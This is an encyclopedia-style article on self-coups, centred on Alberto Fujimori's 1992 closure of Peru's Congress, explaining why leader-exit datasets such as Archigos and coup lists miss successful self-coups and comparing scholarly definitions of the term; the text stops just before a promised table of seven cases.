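# Self-coups and incumbent entrenchment: seizures of power that leave the leader in office

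## Fujimori's self-coup of April 1992

A self-coup (a translation of the Spanish *autogolpe*) is a quick, illegal move by a sitting leader against other state institutions, or against an election, to gain more power or stay in office. The leader may close the legislature, dismiss judges, rule by decree or refuse to accept a lost vote. In an ordinary coup, soldiers or other insiders try illegally to remove the sitting leader. A successful self-coup leaves the same person in office, with fewer institutions able to stop him.

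The practice is older than its Spanish name. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte won the French presidency in 1848 for a four-year term, and the constitution barred him from running for a second consecutive term. On 2 December 1851, his troops occupied the National Assembly while police arrested leading deputies. Voters approved the coup in a plebiscite later that month, and a year after the coup he became Emperor Napoleon III.

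Peru's case brought the term "self-coup" into wide use. President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress on 5 April 1992, dismissed much of the judiciary, and remained president for more than eight years afterward.

### A president without a majority

Fujimori ran Peru's National Agrarian University and hosted a television programme before he entered politics. He founded his party, Cambio 90 ("Change 90"), in October 1989. According to the timeline in Barricade's *election : peru 1990 / 1992*, a national poll still put him in the low single digits about a month before the vote of 8 April 1990. No candidate won a majority. Fujimori came second to the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, then beat him in the June run-off. The political scientist Maxwell Cameron (1998) points out in *Presidential Coups d'État and Regime Change* that a run-off allows the runner-up of the first round to win the presidency without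 controlling Congress. Fujimori had no majority in either chamber.

Fujimori took office on 28 July 1990 and adopted the harsh economic stabilisation he had campaigned against. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994) describes him as governing largely by decree and quarrelling with Congress and the courts from the start. Congress nevertheless gave him power in June 1991 to legislate for 150 days on pacification, jobs and private investment. In the days before that power lapsed in mid-November, he issued many decrees, some of which widened the army's authority and put armed peasant patrols under military command in the emergency zones. Congress had 30 days to accept, change or reject the decrees before they automatically became law. By 4 December it had passed a bill that repealed or modified some of them.

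Fujimori presented Congress's actions as obstruction. Cameron disputes that account, citing the legislation and the parliamentary debates. On his reading, the legislators were trying to regulate the executive, which Fujimori found highly irritating. They wanted the president to justify his decrees before Congress, to treat emergency decrees as temporary exceptions to ordinary law, and to accept that ministers answered for the government's acts.

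Fujimori also justified the coup by the war against Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency led by the philosophy professor Abimael Guzmán that had been fighting the Peruvian state since May 1980. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada collected estimates that the group controlled 25 to 40 percent of the country and had 5,000 to 20,000 members. A Senate commission counted 22,443 killings in the conflict between 1980 and 1991. For 1991 alone, it attributed 1,395 deaths to the security forces and 1,314 to Shining Path. By early 1992 the insurgents had brought the war to Lima, where almost 40 percent of their attacks took place. The emergency was real, and many Peruvians feared that the state might lose the war.

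Fujimori also had a private reason to fear an independent Congress and judiciary. Cameron and Jaramillo (2022), in *Challenges to Democracy in the Andes*, write that he had authorised a massacre in the Barrios Altos neighbourhood of Lima a few months before the coup, and so knew, as most Peruvians did not, that he was in legal jeopardy. They conclude that he weakened accountability to secure impunity for himself and his allies in the army. This motive is inferred, but it fits his choice of targets, since congressional committees had been investigating human rights abuses.

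### The night of 5 April

In his televised address that Sunday, *Mensaje a la Nación del Presidente del Perú*, Fujimori (1992) began by saying that his government had been building for twenty months a "real democracy", free of privilege. He then announced that he was dissolving Congress and "reorganising" the judiciary, the constitutional tribunal, the public prosecutor's office and the office of the comptroller general, which audits public spending.

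The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Peru* (1993) records that troops closed the legislature and kept its members out of their offices, and that security forces with tanks occupied the Palace of Justice. The presidents of both chambers were placed under house arrest, and the army detained other deputies, opposition leaders and a journalist. Military personnel also moved into newspapers, magazines and broadcasters. A radio station that broadcast a call for civil disobedience went off the air. Security forces twice stopped the wife of Alan García, Fujimori's predecessor, from filing a habeas corpus petition for her husband.

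Article 4 of Decree Law 25418 dissolved Congress, and Article 5 transferred legislative power to the government, which would exercise it by decree. The 1979 constitution gave no basis for this. Its Articles 227 to 229 set out how a president could dissolve the Chamber of Deputies, but Fujimori ignored that procedure, and Article 230 barred him from dissolving the Senate. The Commission added that Articles 206 and 210 listed such conduct among the grounds for impeachment.

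The purge of the courts came in numbered steps over the next three weeks:

| Measure | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decree Laws 25419 and 25420 | 8 April | Removed the comptroller general; suspended most judicial and prosecutors' offices for ten working days |
| Decree Law 25422 | 9 April | Removed all eight members of the Tribunal of Constitutional Guarantees |
| Decree Law 25423 | 9 April | Removed 13 Supreme Court justices |
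| Decree Law 25424 | 9 April | Removed members of the national and district councils of the judiciary |
| Decree Law 25445 | 23 April | Removed 130 judges and prosecutors and barred them from challenging the dismissal in court |

The government also dismissed the attorney general on 7 April. A further decree weakened *amparo*, the court action by which Peruvians defend constitutional rights. Judges had previously suspended a contested act as soon as somebody filed, but the decree allowed this only if the threat to a right was obvious. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights did not deny that the judiciary needed reform, but it objected that the government had dismissed judges first and offered to consider appeals afterwards, when it could have continued the cases already open against suspect judges.

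In May the government rewrote the terrorism law. Police could now hold suspects incommunicado for fifteen days without a lawyer, and judges whose identities were secret would try them. The same decree removed forced disappearance from the penal code, under which officials had faced at least fifteen years in prison for the crime.

### The army and the public

The armed forces declared their support for the coup on 6 April, saying it was imperative to achieve economic reform, suppress drug trafficking and corruption, and rebuild inefficient institutions. Observers cited by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada suspected that the military was acting in its own interest, because the opposition in Congress had been stalling decrees that strengthened it and officers wanted to fight the insurgency without civilian control. Members of the dissolved Congress declared the presidency vacant and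 swore in the first vice-president, Máximo San Román, but the army did not obey him.

Most of the public sided with the president. Ipsos' *El autogolpe 20 años después* (2012) puts approval at 80 percent. *El Fujigolpe*, a Peruvian article from the aftermath, reported enthusiasm in almost every social sector but a nearly unanimous defence of the constitution among the political class. In *Perfiles de una cultura política autoritaria*, Monzón Arribas, Roiz Célix and Fernández Antón surveyed Lima, Callao, Arequipa and Cuzco in 1992 and found very negative views of the parties and of Congress and the constitutional tribunal, both of which Fujimori had closed.

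The approval was conditional, however. According to Ipsos (2017), 80 percent of Peruvians expected the government to keep to the electoral calendar, and 71 percent said they would disapprove of Fujimori if he did not soon return to constitutional rule. Support for the coup also fell from 71.7 percent in April to 40.9 percent in June, according to another set of polls, which the Canadian board took from a regional newsletter. The earliest figures deserve some caution, because soldiers occupied newsrooms in the days just after the broadcast and opponents struggled to be heard. But several sources agree on a large majority in April, and about two days of censorship hardly explain all of it.

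The capture of Guzmán in September 1992 restored much of the president's standing and, as Cameron and Jaramillo observe, seemed to confirm that the coup had been a good decision. It was weaker evidence for the coup than it seemed, because the police intelligence group that found him had existed since 1990 and did not depend on the closing of Congress. Twenty years later, 47 percent of Peruvians polled by Ipsos said the coup had been necessary, but only 37 percent would approve of it again in the same circumstances.

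### Foreign pressure and a new constitution

The United States reacted within a day. The White House's *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Smith on the Peruvian Government Crisis* (1992) called the coup a "regrettable step backwards" and announced a review of aid to Peru. On 13 April the foreign ministers of the Organization of American States (OAS) met in emergency session. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that they voted 32 to 0, with Peru abstaining, to deplore the seizure of power but imposed no sanctions. Secretary of State James Baker offered help with Peru's economy if constitutional government returned and warned of isolation and deeper poverty otherwise, a serious threat to a government that depended on foreign credit.

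Fujimori responded with a series of timetables. On 21 April he proposed that his own cabinet draft constitutional reforms, without the involvement of any elected body, and put them to a plebiscite in November. On 18 May he went to the OAS meeting in the Bahamas and promised an elected constituent congress instead. The Los Angeles Times' *OAS Reserved as Fujimori Vows Reforms* (1992) reports that the audience was muted and that most delegates thought the speech a step forward, though one from Grenada said "this man hates democracy". In early June he set the vote for October and said that a regular congress would replace the new body the following year. By the end of the month he had moved the election to 22 November and decided that the constituent congress would sit until his own term ended in July 1995.

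The OAS also softened its position. The Journal of Democracy printed its April and May resolutions in *Documents on Democracy* (1993). In April the OAS ministers appealed for the immediate re-establishment of democratic institutional order and sought a dialogue between the government and the parties in the closed legislature. In May they noted Fujimori's promise of a new congress and urged him to restore representative democracy as early as possible, which would allow full aid. Foreign pressure thus led Fujimori to call elections for a constituent congress, which he had not at first intended to do, but it did not bring back the Congress elected in 1990 or the judges he had removed.

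Parts of the opposition boycotted the November election, and Fujimori's list won 44 of the 80 seats. The new body wrote a constitution that broadened executive powers and allowed a sitting president one immediate re-election, which the 1979 constitution had forbidden. Voters approved it in October 1993 with 52 percent of the vote, a narrow result for a president at the height of his success against Shining Path. The Peruvian scholar Ramón Pajuelo, in *5 de abril tres décadas después*, calls the referendum's transparency doubtful.

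### Re-election, third term and fall

Fujimori won the 1995 presidential election with 64 percent of the vote and took 67 of the 120 seats in the new Congress. He was genuinely popular because the insurgency had retreated and the economy had recovered. Cameron found that the congresses elected after the coup showed little initiative. By the time he wrote, the 1995 Congress had not investigated any wrongdoing by the executive or the armed forces. Mauceri (1997) describes a president without a traditional party who governed through a circle of technocrats and an informal network of personal loyalists, and who held social demands in check partly by outright repression. The National Intelligence Service grew so powerful under Vladimiro Montesinos that Fujimori moved into its headquarters.

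The 1993 constitution allowed only one consecutive re-election, which Fujimori had already used. In 1996 his majority in Congress passed a law that excluded his first term from the limit because it had begun under the old constitution. When three members of the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against applying the law to him, Congress dismissed them. He ran again in 2000 and claimed victory, but much of the country rejected the election as illegitimate. *Quien habla es terrorista* recounts how protesters from all over Peru converged on Lima on 27 July, the eve of his third inauguration.

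The third term lasted less than four months. In September a television channel broadcast a video of Montesinos bribing an opposition congressman, and in November Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned. The political scientist Catherine Conaghan, whose book Arce reviewed, calls the whole regime a "permanent coup" because its officials kept violating constitutional rules long after April 1992, including those in the constitution they had written themselves.

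### Why it counts as a coup

The events of April 1992 had everything people ordinarily mean by a coup, except that the president stayed in office. With the armed forces behind him, Fujimori acted against Congress, the Supreme Court, the constitutional tribunal and the officials who audited and prosecuted the government, breaking the articles of the constitution that protected them. In November 2007 Peru's Supreme Court convicted former ministers of rebellion for their part in the coup. Fujimori at first gained the power to legislate alone, and later a judiciary of his own choosing and the right to run again. Without the coup, he would have had to leave office on 28 July 1995.

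Fujimori's self-coup can be compared with two ordinary coups in Peru, one of which failed. In 1968, according to another report by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, the military overthrew President Fernando Belaúnde Terry and dissolved Congress. Fujimori also closed Congress, but he stayed in office. On 13 November 1992, a group of officers under General Jaime Salinas Sedó tried to overthrow Fujimori and failed. They wanted to restore the constitution he had suspended, but theirs was still an ordinary coup attempt because they aimed to remove the sitting president by force.

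Fujimori said that Peru had been heading for anarchy and that he took the risk of giving the state the means to prevent it. His defenders argued that the voters then elected his constituent congress, ratified its constitution and re-elected him, so the people, who are the source of the constitution's authority, had forgiven the breach. Cameron takes this claim seriously and includes later ratification in his definition of the *autogolpe*, in which the executive closes Congress, suspends constitutional guarantees, rules by decree, and uses referendums and new elections to ratify a regime with wider executive powers. Other scholars define the term differently, but on any of these views the vote came after the president had removed the people who could have overruled him, and he set its date and terms. A later majority can make such a regime popular, and may even make the new constitution legitimate,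 but it cannot make the closing of Congress lawful at the time.

Cameron has changed his view of how far Peru remained a democracy after the coup. In 1998 he judged that it had again met the minimum standard of an electoral democracy from 1995, because by then it had held competitive elections for both president and legislature. By 2022, taking into account the third term and the bribery scandal, Cameron and Jaramillo described the regime as electoral authoritarian, meaning that it held elections while the incumbent controlled the institutions that should keep them fair. The later judgement is better supported, since the dismissal of the three judges showed how weak the limits on the president had become. Someone who looked only at how Fujimori took and left office would see an election in 1990 and a resignation in 2000, and would miss the coup.

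## Why leader-exit data miss successful self-coups

Political scientists who study how rulers gain and lose power usually begin with leader-exit data. These list each leader spell, an unbroken period in which one person leads a country, with the date and manner of its beginning and end. The data suit the study of ordinary coups, because a successful one ends one leader's spell and starts another's. Fujimori's self-coup left him in office, so his spell continued.

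### How Archigos records a leader

Archigos is the best-known leader-exit dataset. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a version that covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. The University of Rochester's *Archigos* page offers version 4.1, which runs to 31 December 2015. That version has 3,409 rows, according to the *Archigos* manual page for peacesciencer, a software package that redistributes some of the columns.

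Earlier lists sometimes had two or more people ruling a country at once, or left gaps between leaders. Archigos lists one effective leader at a time, whom Goemans and colleagues define as the person who exercised power de facto. As a working rule, they choose the prime minister in parliamentary systems, the president in presidential systems, and generally the party chairman in communist states. In systems that mix parliamentary and presidential rule, they choose the president, who typically controls foreign policy. Some rulers hold power without the matching office, and the notes that explain difficult cases now fill almost 900 pages.

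A leader's entry is regular if it follows the country's rules and conventions, irregular if it happens through a coup or similar means, and a foreign imposition if another state installs the leader directly. Exits can also be regular, irregular or the work of another state, with a further category for natural death, illness and suicide. The coders call an exit irregular when someone removed the leader against explicit rules and established conventions, usually by force or the threat of it. For exits after 1918, they also record who removed the leader, such as soldiers, rebels or protesters.

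The version of Archigos that ends in 2004 covers 3,025 spells in office. Of these, 1,955 ended regularly, 577 ended irregularly, 249 ended through death, ill health or suicide, and 72 were ended by foreign states. The type of exit is unknown for three, and 169 leaders were still in office when the data stopped. Archigos also records the leader's fate in the first year out of office: no punishment, exile, prison or death.

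### Fujimori's row

The ordinary coup of 1968 against Fernando Belaúnde Terry offers a direct comparison. Applied to Belaúnde and Fujimori, the coding rules give these results:

| | Belaúnde | Fujimori |
|---|---|---|
| Start of spell | July 1963 | July 1990 |
| Manner of entry | Regular | Regular |
| End of spell | October 1968 | November 2000 |
| Manner of exit | Irregular, by the military | Regular, on the written rules |
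| Next leader's entry | Irregular | Regular |

Congress rejected the resignation Fujimori sent from Japan and removed him as morally unfit on 21 November 2000 (Los Angeles Times 2000). The constitution gave Congress that power, and the president of Congress succeeded him as prescribed. A coder who gave more weight to his flight might hesitate to call the exit "regular", but either label would describe how he left office in 2000 and would not record his self-coup of April 1992.

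The variable for Fujimori's fate after leaving office is also limited, because it covers only one year. He stayed in Japan, which had no extradition treaty with Peru, so "exile" is the natural entry. The variable misses his extradition from Chile in 2007 and his conviction in 2009.

In Archigos, the only trace of Fujimori's self-coup is the length of his spell in office. He served 3,769 days, counting to his removal by Congress, whereas the median leader lasted 729 days and the mean was about 1,523. If he had left on 28 July 1995, as the 1979 constitution required, he would have served 1,826 days. His row includes the extra 1,943 days but doesn't link them to the closing of Congress. A president who obeyed the constitution and won re-election where the law allowed it could have an identical row.

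Splitting a leader's time in office into years does not reveal a self-coup. *Add Archigos political leader information to dyad-year and state-year data* documents a function in the peacesciencer package that gives, for each country and year, the number of leaders, whether the leader changed, whether any change was irregular, and who was in office on 1 January and 31 December. For Peru in 1992, it gives one leader, no change, regular or irregular, and Fujimori in office on both dates. Máximo San Román, the rival president, is not counted as a leader because he never exercised power.

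### Failed attempts and changes of office

A successful self-coup creates no exit and no new entry. The leader may leave office years later because of an election, an illness or a coup, and coders classify the exit by that event.

Failed self-coups are more likely to appear in leader-exit data, but they can be hard to tell apart from other exits. Peru's Congress removed Fujimori in 2000, Martín Vizcarra in 2020 and Pedro Castillo in 2022 by declaring each of them morally unfit. Castillo's was a failed self-coup, as he had announced the dissolution of Congress a few hours before his removal. Vizcarra faced accusations of bribery, and Fujimori's self-coup had taken place more than eight years before he was removed. An extension of Archigos to 2022 under its present rules would code all three exits as regular, and no column would distinguish Castillo's from the other two.

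If soldiers force out a president who has overreached, his exit counts as irregular, and he joins the 256 leaders whom their own military removed without foreign support. Some exits could be coded as either regular or irregular. Jorge Serrano of Guatemala closed Congress in May 1993 and lost office a week later, after the constitutional court had ruled against him and the army had abandoned him. The code for his exit depends on whether the coder thinks the court or the army was decisive, and neither code would show that he had attempted a self-coup.

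Other failed self-coups leave no trace in leader-exit data. A president who tries to annul an election, fails, and leaves office on schedule has the same entry as any president who lost at the polls. So does one who withdraws his decrees under pressure and serves out the term.

Leaders can also stay in power by changing their title, and whether the data then show an exit depends on the coder's judgement of who rules. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic did not formally hold the presidency between August 1938 and May 1942, but Goemans and colleagues regard him as the de facto ruler throughout. They also say that Plutarco Elías Calles of Mexico used his influence in the party he had founded to dominate the government from the end of his presidency in 1928 until 1934, so coders had to decide whether he was still ruling.

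The rule about offices and the test of who really held power can conflict, as they did when Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008. Russia mixes presidential and parliamentary elements, so the rule about offices identifies the new president, Dmitry Medvedev, as the leader, but the test of power arguably identifies Putin. Coding by office gives Putin a regular exit in 2008 and a new regular entry in 2012, while coding by power gives him one unbroken spell. Neither version records anything irregular, and the first makes it look as if Putin gave up control when he kept it.

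### Fewer than ten out of 46

Researchers who compile self-coups directly, rather than from leader exits, count 46 by elected leaders. More than four in five succeeded, so at most nine failed. Exit data could therefore include at most those nine failures, and fewer if any of the nine leaders served out a term or made the attempt after 2015.

Even if all nine cases had ended in an irregular exit, they would make up less than 2 percent of the 577 irregular exits that Archigos contained by 2004. Anyone who estimated the success rate of self-coups from leaders' departures would find only leaders who had failed and conclude that self-coups almost never work, although the direct count suggests otherwise.

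The distortion is worse in a comparison with ordinary coups, because exit data record ordinary coups that succeed but self-coups that fail. Fujimori's row shows neither his self-coup of April 1992 nor General Salinas Sedó's failed attempt to overthrow him that November. From 1919 to 2004, soldiers removed 260 leaders in Archigos, with or without foreign support. The gap between 260 and nine comes largely from what the data can register, so it does not show that a leader's own officers are a far greater danger to a constitution than the leader is. The 46 also leave out self-coups by unelected rulers, but including them would add few exits, since exit data miss their successes too.

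### What this does to research on leader survival

Much of the work that uses Archigos asks why some leaders last longer than others. The standard tool is survival analysis, which estimates a hazard: the chance that a leader loses office at a given point, among those who are still in office then. Counted in years, the hazard in year *t* is

h(t) = (leaders who exit in year t) ÷ (leaders in office at the start of year t),

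and the share of leaders who last beyond year *t* is the product (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Suppose that ten presidents take office together, each with a single five-year term. Two of them close their legislatures in the second year and rule for ten years, while the other eight leave on time. The hazard of leaving office is 0.8 in year five, one in year ten, and zero in every other year, including the second, when two of the ten countries lose their constitutional governments. An analyst using these data can see only that two presidents stayed in office unusually long.

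The analyst will then look for differences between those two and the eight, and will probably find some. Economic recovery and the retreat of Shining Path surely helped Fujimori win in 1995, but he could run only because the new constitution allowed it. A model that includes growth and war but not the self-coup will attribute all of the extra years to growth and war.

As Goemans and colleagues explain, many scholars assume that leaders choose policies in order to stay in office, and Archigos lets them test whether a given policy lengthens a leader's tenure. Closing the legislature is one of the clearest examples of such a policy, but exit data include only its effect on tenure and don't record the closure.

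Separating the kinds of exit helps only partly. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) treats regular and irregular removal as separate processes, each with its own hazard. He finds that international conflict barely changes the hazard of regular removal but significantly changes that of irregular removal, a difference that a single hazard would blur. A self-coup mostly affects regular removal, because it disables the elections, term limits and impeachments that would ordinarily remove a leader. Goemans's method could show that the regular hazard had fallen for some leaders, but not that they had lowered it themselves. To show that, researchers would need to add a separate list of self-coups or a yearly measure of institutions. The leader-year version of Archigos makes such data easy to merge, but researchers have to know that the exit data miss self-coups.

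Leaders who are still in office when the data end pose a smaller problem. If the data on the ten presidents stopped after seven years, the two who had seized power would have no recorded exit, and an analyst would know only that each had lasted at least seven years. Statisticians call such a spell in office censored. Survival models can use this partial information, so a cut-off date does not in itself bias them, but it does bias a simple average of completed spells.

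Leaders who are still in office have no exit to code, which is a serious problem for counting seizures of power because entrenched leaders are slow to leave. Alexander Lukashenko became president of Belarus in 1994 and replaced an uncooperative parliament with a compliant one in 1996. When the data in version 4.1 of Archigos ended, at the close of 2015, he had been in office for over 21 years and still had no exit to code.

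A longer series would not remove the problem. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) documents the newer Leader Survival Data, which start in 1789, early enough to cover Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, who ruled before Archigos begins. But a single spell from his election in 1848 to his fall in 1870 would show no break at his self-coup in December 1851, just as Fujimori's shows none in April 1992.

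### Why lists of coups have the same gap

Coup lists record the date of each attempt, whether or not anybody leaves office, so they include the failures that exit data miss. But the usual definition of a coup excludes self-coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011), whose list many researchers use, define coup attempts as "illegal and overt attempts" by soldiers or other members of the state elite "to unseat the sitting executive". Fujimori's action fails this definition only because he was the sitting executive.

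The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, a study of autocratic rulers, quotes this definition and tightens it. An event must target the regime's leader, involve a concrete action such as moving troops, and have at least one serving member of the military behind it. A coup succeeds only if the leader loses power during the event, so a successful self-coup, which leaves the leader in office, cannot count as a successful coup.

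The appendix then lists 78 successful coups against autocratic regimes between 1970 and 2006. Thailand appears once, for the coup of October 1977. The list omits November 1971, when Prime Minister Thanom Kittikachorn, already the head of a military-backed government, dissolved parliament and abolished the constitution. Uruguay also appears once, for June 1976, when the military removed President Juan María Bordaberry. The list omits Bordaberry's own closure of parliament, with the army's help, in 1973. This omission is weaker evidence than the Thai one, because the list excludes coups against democracies and Uruguay still had an elected government in 1973.

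An incumbent's move can occasionally enter a coup list if the coders decide that somebody else was in charge. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists a coup in Cambodia on 5 July 1997, with Norodom Ranariddh as the ousted leader. Ranariddh was first prime minister in a coalition government, and Hun Sen, the second prime minister, drove him out. If the coders had considered Hun Sen the effective ruler, the same fighting would have been a leader's attack on his coalition partner and would not have counted as a coup under their rules. They exclude other events in which the target held only nominal power, and they note that a ruler may use the army to oust such a figure while purging rivals.

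Coup lists can also contain the reverse error, an attempt that the leader invented. The appendix marks an attempt as staged when the leader is the only source of evidence for it and his opponents accuse him of orchestrating it to get rid of rivals. Without that mark, a step towards entrenchment would appear in the data as an attack on the incumbent.

Lists of successful coups and data on leader exits both omit self-coups that leave the leader in office, so checking one against the other will not reveal the gap. A researcher who compares a coup list with the irregular exits in Archigos may find disagreements about dates or about who was really in charge, but will not find Alberto Fujimori's April 1992 self-coup in Peru, which is missing from both.

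### What exit data are good for

Leader-exit data capture upheavals in autocracies that measures of democracy hardly register, but they were not designed to measure how far a ruler has escaped constitutional control. On Polity, a widely used index that runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), Cuba moved from −9 before Fidel Castro's revolution to −7 after it, and Iran moved from −10 before its 1979 revolution to −6 after 1981. These changes are small, but Archigos records an irregular exit followed by an irregular entry in both countries. Goemans and colleagues found almost 30 percent more irregular transitions of this sort than moves across Polity's threshold for democracy, with little overlap between the two sets.

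The data also show what leaders risk when they lose power. Goemans reports that only about 8 percent of leaders who left office regularly suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those removed irregularly. A ruler who expects a coup therefore risks far more than losing office, which may explain some decisions that look reckless from outside. Because the data record when each leader held office, they also let researchers study diplomacy in more detail. In a set of 122 repeated international crises, Goemans and colleagues found that an earlier settlement restrained a challenging state only if the same leader was still in charge.

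Their article indirectly reflects Fujimori's self-coup, though not through Archigos. To study how new democracies fare after dictators fall, they took 56 transitions to democracy from Polity and noted which later collapsed, including Peru's of July 1980. The Center for Systemic Peace, which publishes Polity, lowered Peru's score from 8 to −4 as of 6 April 1992, the day after Fujimori's broadcast.

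## What counts as a self-coup

To find the self-coups that leader-exit data miss, researchers have to list cases one by one, but they have not agreed on what counts. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, found "little conceptual agreement" about what a leader's expansion of power is, and Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, reports that scholars also differ over where and when self-coups have happened. Even Peru is disputed, since one definition counts Fujimori's seizure of power only from the constitution of 1993, more than a year after he closed Congress.

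### Five definitions

Cameron's *autogolpe*, the oldest of the five definitions, requires a president to close Congress, suspend constitutional guarantees and rule by decree until voters ratify his wider powers. Cameron first published it in 1994 and applies it to Peru, Guatemala and Russia. His *Self-Coups* (1998), as other scholars quote it, also requires the president to close the courts and suspend the constitution itself.

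Goldsmith defines a self-coup as a rapid move by a sitting executive leader to "overthrow" their own government and "illegitimately maintain or extend power". The definition doesn't specify which institutions the leader must attack. Goldsmith separates self-coups from ordinary coups but says they overlap with incumbent takeovers, which he describes as incremental and quasi-legal.

John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile the Colpus dataset of coups, write in Asia Times (2024) that every coup involves an attempt to seize executive power through a "concrete, observable and illegal action" by soldiers or civilians. In a self-coup, the incumbent takes or sponsors such action against others in the regime, for example the courts or parliament, to stay in office longer or expand his power.

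Baturo and Tolstrup define an incumbent takeover as any event in which a sitting leader substantially loosens the formal or informal limits on his or her own power, such as by closing a parliament or avoiding a term limit. They wanted a concept that covered both democracies and dictatorships. Scholars of democracy had been studying leaders such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary, and scholars of dictatorship had separately been studying leaders such as Xi Jinping in China, although both groups were describing rulers who escape limits on their power. Some countries also change from one type of regime to the other in the process, as Venezuela did under Hugo Chávez.

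*Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu Qi, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, defines an autocoup as "the extension of an incumbent leader's tenure in office beyond the originally mandated limit" by extra-constitutional means. This is the narrowest definition in what it requires, because a leader who gains power but leaves on time has not carried out an autocoup. It is also the broadest in the methods it covers, because "extra-constitutional" includes steps that break no law but defeat the purpose of the limit. The thesis counts constitutional amendments that let a president run again, postponed elections, one-off extensions, the installation of a figurehead, and elections in which the incumbent takes more than 90 percent of the vote.

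### An objection to the word

Marsteintredet and Malamud (2019), in *Coup with Adjectives*, think that scholars and politicians recognise too many kinds of coup. Terms such as soft, parliamentary, judicial, electoral, market and slow-motion coup have spread while actual coups have become rarer. They draw three tests from Powell and Thyne's definition of an ordinary coup: the perpetrators belong to the state, the target is the chief executive, and the tactics are illegal. An event used to have to pass all three to count as a coup, but people now also call events that fail one or two of them coups, with an adjective in front.

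Marsteintredet and Malamud connect the use of "coup" with adjectives to a finding in psychology that people stretch a concept to cover new cases when the old ones become scarce. In Google Books, mentions of "coup d'état" in English have tracked the number of coup attempts fairly closely since 1949, with a correlation of 0.69. The phrases with adjectives were uncorrelated with coup attempts in English (0.01) and negatively correlated in Spanish (−0.41), but the counts can't show why. They acknowledge that the psychological theory fits imperfectly, because it would predict wider use of the word "coup" on its own. Their English search covered six phrases, which did not include "self-coup".

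They also object that "self-coup" suggests a leader striking himself when he is striking others. They would prefer "incumbent takeover" but concede that the older term is here to stay. They accept self-coups as a legitimate category if a coup can target the regime, meaning the institutions that share power, as well as the government.

The history they recount also supports the term. In the seventeenth century, a coup was an exceptional and illegal act by a prince against other parts of society, supposedly for the general good. The word came to mean the overthrow of a government only after the idea of popular sovereignty had separated the ruler from the state. A president closing a legislature is therefore close to a coup in the original sense. The introduction to *Conceptualizing Coups*, a scholarly forum prompted by the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, argues that narrow definitions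 have helped researchers explain clear-cut coups but have also led them to neglect events that people used to call coups.

The choice of word has practical consequences, because the United States must suspend foreign aid to a country that has had a coup, and the OAS can suspend a member state. This makes the objection more serious for "autocoup" than for "self-coup". Zhu Qi chose "autocoup" partly because "coup" conveys a gravity that "takeover" and "overstay" lack. But Marsteintredet and Malamud say that when a president uses constitutional measures to stay in office longer, the event meets none of their three tests. Many of the cases in the thesis are of this kind, so the name implies an unlawful seizure that may not have happened.

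### Speed, tenure and success

The five definitions differ on whether the act must be illegal, whether it must be sudden, whether it must lengthen the leader's time in office, and whether it must succeed.

Only Goldsmith includes speed in his definition, though Cameron's sequence of closure and decree implies it. Chin and Wright require a concrete action, which coders can date. Baturo and Tolstrup don't need one, because they estimate when each takeover began and how long it lasted. Zhu Qi also allows slow extensions, and dates them by a pivotal event such as a referendum or a legislative vote.

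Requiring a self-coup to be quick fits the word "coup", which means "blow", and gives the event a date, so researchers can list it beside ordinary coups and study what came just before and after it. But the requirement excludes leaders who take power gradually. Alexander Lukashenko's seizure of power in Belarus is hard to date, if there was a single event to date. He spent more than a year ignoring the legislature and defying the constitutional court before the referendum of November 1996, which gave him a new upper house, the power to appoint half of the court, and a term that ran to 2001.

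The main dispute about tenure is whether it should be the defining feature of a self-coup. Zhu Qi, unlike the other scholars, argues that it should, and gives three reasons in a thesis. An ordinary coup ends a leader's tenure early, so its counterpart should prolong it. Leaders have little reason to gather power that a successor will inherit, so they usually expand their power to stay in office. And coders can measure time in office more easily than power.

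The last reason is sound, but the second is doubtful because leaders have other motives. Fujimori had grounds to fear prosecution for the Barrios Altos massacre, and South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol seems to have declared martial law in December 2024 mainly to stop an opposition-led legislature from blocking his policies. The symmetry with ordinary coups holds only if coups matter because they change how long a leader stays in office. A coup also breaks the rules on who may govern and how, and Fujimori broke those rules on 5 April 1992, when he still had more than three years left in his lawful term.

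Zhu Qi's definition of an autocoup does not measure the seizure of power. The thesis dates Peru's autocoup to the adoption of the 1993 constitution, because only then did Fujimori gain the chance of a second term. By that rule, Peru would have had no autocoup if General Salinas Sedó had overthrown Fujimori in November 1992, although Fujimori had closed Congress and purged the courts that April. The thesis also includes Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who obtained an amendment allowing one re-election, was re-elected, and left office on schedule in 2003.

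The last of the four questions, whether failed attempts count, looks easy because researchers have long counted failed ordinary coups as attempts. Chin and Wright define self-coups by the leader's goal, so they also count those that fail. Zhu Qi records whether a leader succeeded, failed and lost office, or failed but served out the original term. Cameron treats Jorge Serrano's week-long attempt in Guatemala as an *autogolpe* even though no referendum ratified it, so an intention to hold one must be enough.

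But Cameron's classification still depends on the outcome. He excludes Belarus and Kazakhstan because both "quickly degenerated into dictatorships". In Kazakhstan, President Nursultan Nazarbayev had dispensed with parliament and used a 1995 referendum to extend his term. In Cameron's scheme, an *autogolpe* ends with the return of competitive elections. He chose this rule because he wanted to examine the claim that such acts can rescue a democracy, which nobody could seriously make for Belarus. A list of self-coups based on this rule, however, would omit the leaders who entrenched themselves most thoroughly.

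Read literally, Baturo and Tolstrup's definition requires that constraints on the leader actually fall, so it excludes an attempt that parliament stops within hours. A success rate calculated from cases that meet this definition would therefore be near 100 percent, whereas one calculated from leader-exit data would be near zero.

### The definitions applied to seven cases

In the table, "yes" and "no" are the scholars' own verdicts, while "fits" and "does not fit" follow from the wording of their definitions.

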